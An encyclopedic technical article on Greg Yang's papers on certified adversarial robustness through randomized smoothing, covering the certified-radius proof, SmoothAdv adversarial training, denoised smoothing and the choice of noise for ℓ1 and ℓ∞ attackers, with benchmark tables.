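# Greg Yang's work on certified adversarial robustness by randomized smoothing

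## Randomized smoothing and the guarantee it gives

Randomized smoothing makes an image classifier provably stable against small malicious changes to its input. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most frequent answer. Greg Yang, then a researcher at Microsoft Research, co-wrote two papers on the method. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers against attacks on their smoothed versions. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) worked out which noise suits which kind of attack and proved a limit on what the method can do.

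The two papers share four authors: Yang, Hadi Salman, Jerry Li and Ilya Razenshteyn. Salman, then on Microsoft's AI residency programme, is the first of seven authors on the 2019 paper, where a footnote lists Yang as "Primary mentor". The 2020 paper has six authors, with Yang and Tony Duan listed first as equal contributors. Its stated aim was a general theory that would cover many pairs of noise type and attack measure. Other groups had derived guarantees for one pair at a time, with substantial effort each time. Yang later published further papers in the Tensor Programs series, on the mathematics of infinitely wide neural networks, and co-founded Elon Musk's company xAI. He left xAI in January 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus*.

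### Defences that broke, and proofs that did not scale

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Denoised smoothing*, a post on Microsoft's research blog, gives the example of a model that easily recognises an elephant grazing in a field. Altering a few pixels makes the model return a very different label, even though the picture looks the same to a human.

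Whether a perturbation is small depends on how it is measured, and researchers mostly use three norms. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the input values, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. The classic guarantee for smoothing uses the ℓ2 norm. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) estimate that a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 (its whole range), ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

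Most early defences were empirical, meaning that their designers tested them against known attacks and reported that the attacks failed. The most successful is adversarial training, which searches for adversarial perturbations during training and trains the network on the altered images. But a failed attack is only weak evidence that a network is stable around an image, because the attacker may not have searched well enough. Researchers later broke most of the empirical defences in the literature with stronger attacks, as Salman and colleagues recount.

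A certified defence proves for each input that no perturbation below some size changes the answer, so no future attack can overturn the guarantee. Earlier methods did not scale to large networks. Exact methods use a solver that either finds a successful perturbation or establishes that none exists. According to Cohen and colleagues, nobody had run them on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and even at that size they worked only on networks whose training had impaired their expressive power. Conservative methods are faster because they replace the set of outputs that a perturbed image can produce with a larger but simpler set. The image is safe if this larger set contains no wrong answer. Otherwise the method cannot certify the image, although it may still be safe. These methods had not scaled to ImageNet either, the standard benchmark of full-size photographs in a thousand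 classes.

Yang also worked on this rival family. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues put a large class of conservative methods, those that relax a network layer by layer into a convex problem, under one framework and spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best bounds it allows. Those bounds hardly improved on existing ones. The smallest adversarial perturbation that an attack could find was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the size the method could prove safe. The barrier applies only to that class of methods, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a tighter relaxation of single neurons that gets past it.

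### From noisy copies to a radius

Smoothing avoids the difficulty because it requires no proof about the network itself. It turns any classifier, however large, into a new one called the smoothed classifier. The original is called the base classifier. For an image x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to x. The noise is independent for each input value, and its standard deviation σ, the noise level, is the same for all images. The guarantee depends only on how often the base classifier predicts each class under noise, so it doesn't depend on the network's architecture.

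Others had already tried randomized smoothing as a heuristic when Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) proved the first guarantee for it in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. They derived it from differential privacy, a theory that bounds how much the output distribution of a randomized computation shifts when its input changes slightly. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) then proved a larger safe radius using Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Smoothed classifiers are more stable than either result showed. Cohen and colleagues found the exact safe radius for Gaussian noise, and the two Microsoft papers build on their guarantee.

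Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier returns the top class under noise, and p_B the probability that it returns the runner-up. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here R is the certified radius and Φ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, so Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

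Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, and so the procedure estimates it:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of the image through the base classifier and take the most frequent class as the guess for the top class.
2. Run 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the guessed class comes back.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, one that exceeds the true value with probability at most 0.001.
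4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula and report the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The guess and the estimate use separate samples because reusing the same ones would overstate the probability of a class that won the small vote partly by luck. Salman and colleagues kept these settings. The code that Yang and colleagues released guesses the class from 64 copies but, like theirs, certifies with 100,000 samples and a failure rate of 0.001.

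In practice the procedure sets p_B = 1 − p_A instead of estimating it, as if every other answer had gone to a single class. This shortens the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which never overstates the certified radius but can understate it. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and a true runner-up probability of 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the short one gives 0.13. The two formulas agree when all the other answers do go to one class, and the difference matters little when p_A is close to 1.

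With σ = 0.5, the short formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64, when p_A is 0.9, and 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, when p_A is 0.99. A base classifier that errs a tenth as often under noise therefore has a radius not quite twice as large. Estimating p_A from samples reduces the radius slightly. If the base classifier assigns the top class to 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.989 instead of 0.99, and the radius is 1.145.

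Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. If the base classifier returns the same class for all 100,000 noisy copies, the best available lower bound on p_A is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. No image can get a larger certified radius with this many samples, even if the base classifier returns the same class everywhere and the true radius is infinite. At σ = 0.5 the limit is 1.9, and it rises very slowly with more samples.

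For a fixed p_A, the certified radius grows with σ, but p_A falls as the noise obscures the image. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, since a network trained only on clean images may not classify noisy ones correctly, but the trade-off remained. The usual measure in the field is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that a smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, their classifier with σ = 0.25 had a plain accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3.0, a radius that could not be certified with σ = 0.25, but plain accuracy fell to 44%.

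### Why the answer cannot change inside the radius

Counting the base classifier's answers on noisy copies of one image can also prove something about nearby images. A perturbation δ of the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap. The base classifier's behaviour on one cloud therefore constrains its behaviour on the other. The proof must establish how much the vote can change in the worst case, over every base classifier with the same p_A.

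Cohen and colleagues answered this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical test. Salman and colleagues give a shorter proof in an appendix, which puts a speed limit on the vote. Set σ = 1 for the moment, and write p(x) for the probability that the base classifier returns class A on a noisy copy of x. Now move x slightly in some direction u, a vector of length one. The rate at which p(x) changes is

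E[f(x + X)(X·u)],

where X is the noise, f is 1 where the base classifier returns A and 0 elsewhere, E is the average over the noise, and X·u is how far a given draw of noise lies in the direction u.

When p(x) is fixed at some value p, this rate is largest if f gives the answer A to exactly the draws furthest along u, those with X·u ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p). The noise draws that receive A must have total probability p, and a draw contributes more the further it lies along u. Any other f with the same p leaves out some draws inside this region and includes some outside it, so swapping them raises the rate. The worst base classifier is therefore a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to u that separates class A from everything else.

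For the half-space, the rate equals the height of the Gaussian bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p). The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is one divided by that height. By the chain rule, the rate of change of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is the product of the two, which is 1. So Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1 per unit of ℓ2 distance, for any network and in any direction. For general σ, the limit is 1/σ. A function whose rate of change is bounded in this way is called Lipschitz.

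A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can lower Φ⁻¹ of the top class's probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹ of any rival's probability by at most the same amount. The initial gap between these two values is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) for the runner-up and at least that large for any other rival. The values can become equal only if 2‖δ‖/σ is at least Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius R.

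The bound is strong because it uses Φ⁻¹(p(x)) rather than p(x). Salman and colleagues also prove that p(x) itself changes by at most √(2/π), or about 0.8, per unit of distance at σ = 1. That limit alone cannot certify a radius above roughly 0.63σ, even if the vote is unanimous, whereas Φ⁻¹(p_A) grows without bound as p_A approaches 1.

R is the largest radius that can be proved from p_A and p_B alone. Cohen and colleagues show that for any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version changes its answer, and this classifier is again a half-space. If the base classifier is linear with two classes, R is exactly the distance to its decision boundary. A deep network is not a half-space, and its smoothed version may well be stable beyond R, but proving this would require information about the network besides how often it gives each answer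 under noise.

### What the certificate does not cover

The certificate covers only perturbations with ℓ2 norm below R. A small rotation of a photograph or a change in its lighting preserves its meaning but alters thousands of pixels at once, and usually lies far outside a radius of one or two. Gaussian noise is also poorly suited to the ℓ∞ norm, under which an attacker may change every pixel by a little. Other noise distributions work better for some other norms, but in high dimension this kind of smoothing still cannot give useful guarantees for ℓ∞.

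A smoothed classifier can also give an image the same wrong label throughout the certified radius, so certified accuracy counts only the inputs that it classifies correctly.

Because the procedure relies on sampling, each run has a probability of up to 0.001 of certifying a radius that is too large. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, that allows an average of up to ten false certificates. The user sets this limit in advance, and taking more samples does not remove the risk. Cohen and colleagues found that a stricter limit hardly changes certified accuracy.

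The theorem also assumes exact probabilities, while a working system votes over a finite number of noisy copies of the input and abstains when the vote is close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change the true majority, but may be able to make the vote so close that the system abstains most of the time.

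## Training the classifier against attacks on its smoothed version

Larger certified radii require a base classifier that is right more often on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues had trained theirs on images with added noise. Salman and colleagues kept the same networks, noise and certification procedure, but altered each training image with an attack on the smoothed classifier before adding noise. They named the attack SmoothAdv, and the name is now also used for the training method.

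### Attacking a vote

An attacker normally follows the gradient of a network's error, which shows how to change each pixel so that the error grows fastest. A count of votes over a sample of noisy copies gives no usable gradient, because a tiny change to the image usually alters none of the votes. Salman and colleagues therefore attacked the probabilities behind the votes. Before it settles on a class, a neural network assigns a probability to each one. Let F(x) be the probability it assigns to the true class of an image x. Among all images x′ within an ℓ2 distance ε of x, SmoothAdv searches for the one that maximises

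−log E[F(x′ + X)],

where X is the noise and E is the average over it. Cohen and colleagues had suggested a similar-looking objective, E[−log F(x′ + X)], and found that attacks based on it did not work well.

The order of the logarithm and the average matters. Suppose that there are two classes and two noisy copies, and that the attacker must choose between two perturbations:

| | F on the two copies | −log of the average | Average of −log |
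|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation 1 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 2.31 |
| Perturbation 2 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The older objective favours perturbation 1, which fools the network badly on one copy and not at all on the other. The logarithm's magnitude grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so one very wrong copy can dominate the average even though it counts for only one vote. SmoothAdv favours perturbation 2, which changes both votes.

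The average over all possible noise cannot be computed exactly, so the attack draws m noise samples and takes the gradient of −log of the mean of F over the m noisy copies of the input. This estimate is slightly biased, but it approaches the true gradient as m grows. Salman and colleagues also tried an unbiased estimate that needs only the network's outputs, not its gradient. It produced a weak attack, probably because it varies too much from one sample to the next.

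SmoothAdv with m = 1 did worse than an ordinary attack on the base classifier when used against the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. SmoothAdv grew stronger as m increased, up to about 128 samples.

### One training step

For each batch of images, training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw m noise samples for each image.
2. Add them to the image, average the network's probabilities for the true class over the m copies, and compute the gradient of −log of that average with respect to the image.
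3. Move the image a short way along the gradient. If it is now further than ε from the original, pull it back to that distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken T steps, with the same m noise samples each time.
5. Add those same noise samples to the attacked image and update the network's weights so that it gives the true class on the m noisy copies.

Reusing the noise makes the attack more stable because every step optimizes the same objective. On CIFAR-10, m ranged from 1 to 8 and T from 2 to 10. On ImageNet, m was always 1 and T was 1 or 2. The limit ε started at zero and rose to its full value over the first ten epochs. A larger final ε lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones.

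The guarantee comes entirely from the certification step, which is run after training and is unchanged. Salman and colleagues call the training a heuristic. It proves nothing about the network, because the attack may miss the worst perturbation and targets averaged probabilities, while the certificate concerns votes. Poor training leads to small certified radii, but does not make them less valid.

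### What the training gained

On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0 and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5. On CIFAR-10, with the deeper ResNet-110, certified accuracy rose from 61% to 73% at radius 0.25 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. The new classifiers' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was even higher than the older ones' accuracy under the SmoothAdv attack. For the best CIFAR-10 models at radius 1.0, the rate at which certification abstained fell from 29.5% to 5.8%.

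More data helped mainly at small radii. The team tried pre-training on a shrunken version of ImageNet and adding 500,000 unlabelled images, which an ordinary network had labelled. Together, these raised CIFAR-10 certified accuracy at radius 0.25 to 81%. At radius 1.0, the unlabelled images alone gave 40%, and the combination gave 37%, slightly less than SmoothAdv without extra data.

Each of these figures comes from the best of many models at that radius. For ImageNet, the team trained 24 SmoothAdv models with different noise levels, attacks and values of ε, and no single model achieves all the results. The model that reaches 56% at radius 0.5 uses σ = 0.25, so its sampling limit of 3.8σ is 0.95 and it cannot certify any image at radius 1.0. The model that reaches 17% at radius 3.5 classifies only 35% of clean images correctly, compared with 44% for the best earlier model at that radius.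 On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the best SmoothAdv model at radius 0.25 has a clean accuracy of 85%, compared with 77% for the best earlier model at that radius.

The ImageNet figures also come from only 500 test images, so their sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The sample is small because certification takes a lot of compute. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on reducing that compute, estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

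Ordinary adversarial training does not give the same benefit. Salman and colleagues attacked the base classifier directly and trained on the attacked images, either unchanged or with noise added afterwards. Both versions gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv. All three methods used m = 1 and two attack steps, so SmoothAdv's advantage came from attacking the image with the noise already on it.

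Larger values of m tended to help further. In one CIFAR-10 setting (σ = 0.25, ε = 1.0), going from one noise sample to eight raised clean accuracy from 64% to 73% and certified accuracy from 59% to 65% at radius 0.25, but only from 45% to 46% at radius 0.75. Larger values also make training slower, because every attack step runs the network on all m copies. CIFAR-10 training took between a few hours and a few days on one GPU, depending on m and T. ImageNet training took two to six days on four GPUs, with SmoothAdv at the slower end.

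### How new the attack was

Salman and colleagues submitted the paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where it had four reviewers. One found the attack "very closely related" to Expectation over Transformation, an earlier method that looks for perturbations that still work after random changes to the image. Another wrote that all the building blocks already existed, and a third that the new objective "seems simply like correcting a bug" in the work of Cohen and colleagues. All three raised their scores to 7 after the authors replied. The first accepted that the change to the earlier attack was significant and might look obvious only in hindsight. The third was persuaded mainly by the short proof of the certified radius.

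The training settings partly support the reviewers' view. With one noise sample (m = 1), −log of the average equals the average of −log, so the two objectives are identical. Every ImageNet model used m = 1, so the new objective cannot explain the ImageNet gains. In the CIFAR-10 setting above, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 43% with noise-only training, 53% with m = 1 and 56% with m = 8. Most of the improvement was therefore present at m = 1, and some of the rest may come from training on more noisy copies. The paper's contribution to training was mostly a working combination of known parts. The objective matters more for the attack, which needs many samples to be strong.

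### Easy images and hard ones

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, by Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), criticizes how this kind of training affects different images and shows that average certified radius rewards progress on images that are already easy. Many papers after 2019 ranked methods by this metric, which is the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0, which adds as much to the average as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on another. Raising p_A adds nothing to the average if it stays below one half. On a balanced two-class dataset, a classifier that always returns the same class can score higher than one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

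On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.56 for training on Gaussian noise alone, 0.68 for SmoothAdv and 0.76 for CAT-RS, a 2023 method that treats easy and hard images differently. Sun and colleagues found that the specialised methods had gained on easy images and lost on hard ones. SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 23.7% to 33.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 68.7% to 65.3%. To show how misleading the average could be, they discarded hard images during training, sampled easy ones more often and searched for noise that still fooled the network on them. Their method matched CAT-RS's average radius of 0.76.

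The 2019 paper reported the best certified accuracy at each radius instead of that average. Sun and colleagues recommend this measure when the number of samples is fixed. On this measure, SmoothAdv beat noise-only training at every radius in the paper's tables. But the objection about hard images still applies. The main tables begin at radius 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ImageNet, so they omit clean accuracy, where the loss appears. A NeurIPS reviewer had asked for clean accuracy in the main tables, and the authors put it in an appendix.

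Accuracy at a single large radius can also mislead. Salman and colleagues list one CIFAR-10 run at σ = 1.0 that ended with 10% accuracy on clean images and at every radius up to 2.25, the pattern of a network that gives every image the same label. At radius 2.25, this useless classifier is still more accurate than the one trained only with noise at the same level, which gets 8%.

### Denoisers instead of special training

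SmoothAdv requires a new network for every noise level. In 2020 Salman and Yang, with co-authors at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, proposed denoised smoothing, which leaves an existing classifier unchanged and puts a second network in front of it to remove the Gaussian noise. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so it also holds for the denoiser and classifier combined.

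The Microsoft team trained some denoisers to reproduce the clean image and others to preserve the classifier's label for it. The second approach worked better on CIFAR-10, but it requires gradients from the classifier. When the team had no access to those gradients, they used other classifiers as substitutes. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 4% to 33% with full access to the classifier and to 31% without it. Both figures are well below the 49% that Cohen and colleagues achieved, but the method doesn't require retraining the classifier, and the team applied it to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

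Better denoisers then came from image generation. A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, and generates images by starting from pure noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a publicly available diffusion model in front of a publicly available classifier. The diffusion model takes as input a mixture of √α parts image and √(1 − α) parts noise, where α depends on the chosen strength. They therefore picked the strength at which (1 − α)/α equals σ², multiplied the noisy image by √α and ran the denoiser once. Running the full chain of denoising steps, as in image generation, gave lower accuracy. They argue that every further step adds fresh noise and can only destroy information about the original.

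This raised ImageNet certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71.1% without any training. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, then reintroduced adversarial training in another form. When a denoiser misestimates the noise, it produces an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. The researchers search for noise that makes this error as harmful as possible and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images.

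The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with the best model at each radius. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | ImageNet 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | CIFAR-10 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, noise only | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 | 61 | 43 | 22 |
| Salman and colleagues, SmoothAdv | 56 | 45 | 28 | 20 | 73 | 58 | 38 |
| SmoothAdv with extra data | – | – | – | – | 81 | 63 | 40 |
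| Microsoft, trained denoiser | 33 | 14 | – | – | 56 | 41 | 19 |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion denoiser | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 46.6 |

SmoothAdv stayed competitive longest at large radii. It still beat the plain diffusion denoiser at radius 3.0 on ImageNet and at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, even though Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifier. With extra data, it also led slightly at radius 0.25. Carlini and colleagues report only 74.9% for SmoothAdv at that radius because they leave out models with noise levels below 0.25.

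Much of the newer method's advantage at small radii comes from larger classifiers and more training data. The ImageNet classifier of Carlini and colleagues has 305 million parameters, more than ten times as many as a ResNet-50. Hedayatnia and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 using a ResNet-110 classifier for all of them. With that classifier, the fine-tuned diffusion method reached 69.6% at radius 0.25 and 57.0% at 0.5, both below SmoothAdv with extra data. Their own method beat SmoothAdv only at radii of 0.75 and above. Their ImageNet figures are the highest in the table at every radius, but they come from 100 test images, so the 74% could be off by about nine points in either direction.

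All these rows combine several models, each with its own noise level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes a single system that chooses the noise level for each image. One smoothed classifier picks σ, and a second classifies the image with that σ. The answer is safe as long as neither σ nor the class can change, so the certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. The proof adapts the speed-limit argument from the 2019 paper, because proofs that use the Neyman–Pearson lemma allow σ to vary only slightly between images.

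On CIFAR-10 the system certifies 57.5% of images at radius 0.25 and 45.3% at 0.5. It also certifies some at 2.5, which a model with σ = 0.25 cannot do. It takes about 60% more computing time than ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet it certifies 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. The diffusion method with σ fixed at 0.5 certifies more at the first two radii, 64.4% and 52.4% in the same tests, but none at 2.0.

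## Choosing the noise to match the attack

SmoothAdv and the denoisers improved the base classifier but kept the Gaussian noise, which suits an attacker limited in ℓ2 norm. Yang and colleagues asked which noise gives the largest certified radius against attackers limited in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. Gaussian noise is a baseline for both. A perturbation's ℓ1 norm is never smaller than its ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ2 radius R is also a valid ℓ1 radius. For ℓ∞ the radius shrinks to R/√d, where d is the number of input values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image), because small changes to every value add up to a large ℓ2 distance.

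### The growth function and two ways to bound it

A noisy copy of an image x lands in any given region of image space with some probability p. When an attacker shifts x by v, the noisy copies shift with it, and this probability can change. The growth function G(p, v) is the highest probability that any region starting at p can reach after the shift. Certification concerns the region where the base classifier returns something other than the top class. That region starts at probability 1 − p_A, so the smoothed classifier's answer is safe as long as G(1 − p_A, v) stays below one half for every v the attacker may use.

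By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst region consists of the points whose probability density rises by the largest factor when the cloud shifts. For Gaussian noise, this region is a half-space. For most other noise, its shape is hard to describe, and Yang and colleagues developed two methods for dealing with it.

The level set method computes the growth function exactly. It slices the noise into surfaces of equal density, called level sets, which are nested spheres for Gaussian noise and nested cubes for some other kinds. It then calculates how much of each surface belongs to the worst region and adds up the results. For a chosen radius, a binary search finds the worst region whose probability is exactly one half after the shift, and the method records that region's probability before the shift. Repeating this for many radii produces a table for looking up the certified radius from 1 − p_A.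 The calculation is feasible only for very symmetric level sets, such as spheres and cubes.

The differential method applies more widely. Let h(p) be the fastest rate at which a region of probability p can grow per unit of perturbation, over all regions and all directions. Raising the region's probability from p to p + dp then takes a perturbation of at least dp/h(p). To change the answer, the attacker must raise the probability of wrong answers from 1 − p_A to 1/2, which takes at least

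R = ∫ dp/h(p), integrated from p = 1 − p_A to p = 1/2.

This generalises the speed-limit proof from the 2019 paper and gives the same radius for Gaussian noise. The density of Laplace noise falls exponentially with the noise's ℓ1 norm. Against an ℓ1 attacker, its h(p) is p/λ, where λ sets the width of the noise, and the integral gives a radius of λ ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))). Teng and colleagues had found the same radius in 2019.

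The differential method can understate the radius, because it allows a different worst region at every step, while a real classifier has the same region throughout. The understatement is small in practice. For one noise distribution with spherical level sets, the two methods gave slightly different radii in two and four dimensions and indistinguishable radii in 32. The differential method also usually produces a formula instead of a table. Together, the two methods gave radii for more than a dozen families of noise.

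### Uniform noise against an ℓ1 attacker

Uniform noise adds an independent random number between −λ and λ to each input value, so the noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, centred on x. If the attacker changes one input value by r, the cube shifts by r along that axis, and a fraction r/(2λ) of its volume now lies outside the old cube.

In the worst case, the base classifier is wrong everywhere outside the old cube. Those errors do not lower p_A, because no noisy copy of the original image lands there. If its other errors all lie where the two cubes overlap, the attacker keeps them and gains the whole slab. No classifier can do worse, because the noise has the same density in both cubes wherever they overlap. The rate h(p) is therefore 1/(2λ) for every p up to one half, and the integral gives

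R = 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

With λ = 2 and p_A = 0.9, for example, wrong answers start with a probability of 0.1 and gain 0.25 per unit of perturbation, so the attacker needs 1.6 units to reach one half. Spreading the change over several input values doesn't help the attacker, because the fraction of the cube that sticks out is still at most the sum of the absolute changes divided by 2λ. The bound therefore depends only on the perturbation's ℓ1 norm.

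Lee, Yuan and colleagues proved this certificate in 2019. Yang and colleagues credit them in the 2020 paper and contribute a general rule that includes it. The rule applies when the noise on each input value is independent and symmetric, with a log-concave density (roughly, a single peak and tails no heavier than exponential). The exact ℓ1 radius is then the number that the noise on one input value stays below with probability p_A. The rule gives the Gaussian, Laplace and uniform radii.

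### Wulff crystals

The sliding cube also suggests how to look for the best noise. If the noise is spread evenly over a shape of volume 1, a slight shift makes part of the shape stick out of its original position. For a convex shape, the volume of that part is the length of the shift times the area of the shadow the shape casts in the direction of the shift. The smaller this volume is under the worst shift allowed to the attacker, the larger the certified radius for a given p_A.

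An ℓ2 attacker can move equally far in every direction, and the best shape for the noise is a ball. For an ℓ1 attacker, the best shape is a cube with its sides along the pixel axes. Changing one pixel shifts the cube along an axis, the direction in which its shadow is smallest. The shadow is larger in a diagonal direction, but a diagonal shift with the same ℓ1 norm covers a shorter Euclidean distance, and the two effects cancel.

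An ℓ∞ attacker does the most damage by changing every pixel by the full amount allowed, which moves the image along a diagonal. In two dimensions the best shape for the noise is a square standing on one corner, and in three it is a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with twelve diamond-shaped faces. In higher dimensions the shape has no simple description and is hard to sample from.

These shapes are called Wulff crystals, after the Russian physicist George Wulff, who proposed in 1901 that a crystal takes the shape with the least surface energy for its volume. The proof that they are optimal for smoothing uses the same property. For any shape, the worst shift exposes at least as much as the average over the attacker's extreme shifts, such as the single-pixel changes for ℓ1. The Wulff crystal minimises this average, which is a kind of surface energy. It also looks the same from each of these directions,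 so its worst case equals its average and no other shape can have a better worst case.

The table gives the volume that sticks out per unit of perturbation for three shapes of volume 1, calculated from the high-dimensional limits that Yang and colleagues derive, with d = 3,072. Lower values are better. The cross-polytope, which is an octahedron in three dimensions, is the shape of the level sets of Laplace noise.

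| Shape | ℓ1 attacker | ℓ∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1 | 3,072 |
| Ball | 1.65 | 91 |
| Cross-polytope | 2.72 | 120 |

The cube is the best of the three against ℓ1 and by far the worst against ℓ∞. The ball is close to optimal against ℓ∞. A partly heuristic calculation gives the true ℓ∞ crystal the same value as the ball in high dimension, so using the crystal's complicated shape instead would bring almost no improvement.

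Another theorem extends the result to noise of varying density. It compares symmetric noise distributions for which the region where the density exceeds any given value has the same volume. Among these, the distribution whose level sets are Wulff crystals has the smallest h(1/2). It therefore gives the largest radii for images that the smoothed classifier barely gets right, with p_A just above one half. The theorem does not cover higher values of p_A or compare distributions with different volumes, such as uniform and Gaussian noise.

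Both gaps matter in practice. Researchers usually compare kinds of noise at equal variance. Uniform noise with λ = 2 has a standard deviation of 1.15 per input value, and at that noise level the three ℓ1 radii are:

| p_A | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 1.31 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 2.69 | 3.19 |

At equal variance and p_A = 0.6, the certified radii follow the order that the geometry suggests, with uniform noise (cubes) ahead of Gaussian (balls) and Gaussian ahead of Laplace (cross-polytopes). At p_A = 0.99 the order is reversed, and uniform noise falls behind Gaussian at about 0.93. Uniform noise changes each input value by at most λ, and its certified radius is also at most λ, while the other two radii grow without limit as p_A approaches 1. Uniform noise is therefore the worst of the three on images that the base classifier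 almost always gets right under noise.

### What the noise did in experiments

Yang and colleagues nevertheless found that uniform noise did best against ℓ1 attacks. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each kind of noise at various levels, and took the best model at each radius. The previous best results came from Laplace noise. At ℓ1 radius 2.0, uniform noise raised certified accuracy from 26% to 42% on ImageNet and from 16% to 43% on CIFAR-10.

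| Certified accuracy (%) at ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60 | 55 | 48 | 43 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 27 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70 | 60 | 47 | 39 | 28 |

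Stability training penalises a network when its output on a noisy copy of an image differs from its output on the clean image. It tended to give the best results of the four training methods the team tried, which included SmoothAdv. Pre-training on downsampled ImageNet further raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, to 74% at radius 0.5 and 33% at radius 4.0.

The comparison is slightly uneven at large radii because the team tried noise levels up to 3.5 for uniform noise but only up to 1.5 for Laplace. Uniform noise needs the higher levels because the radius it certifies cannot exceed λ, or about 1.73σ. Certifying a radius of 4.0 therefore takes a σ of at least 2.3.

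Most of the improvement seems to come from training rather than the certificate. At the same noise level, a Wide ResNet learned to classify images with uniform noise much more accurately than images with Gaussian or Laplace noise. This advantage was smaller for AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and absent for a simple fully connected network, where uniform noise still certified more images than the other two, but by a smaller margin.

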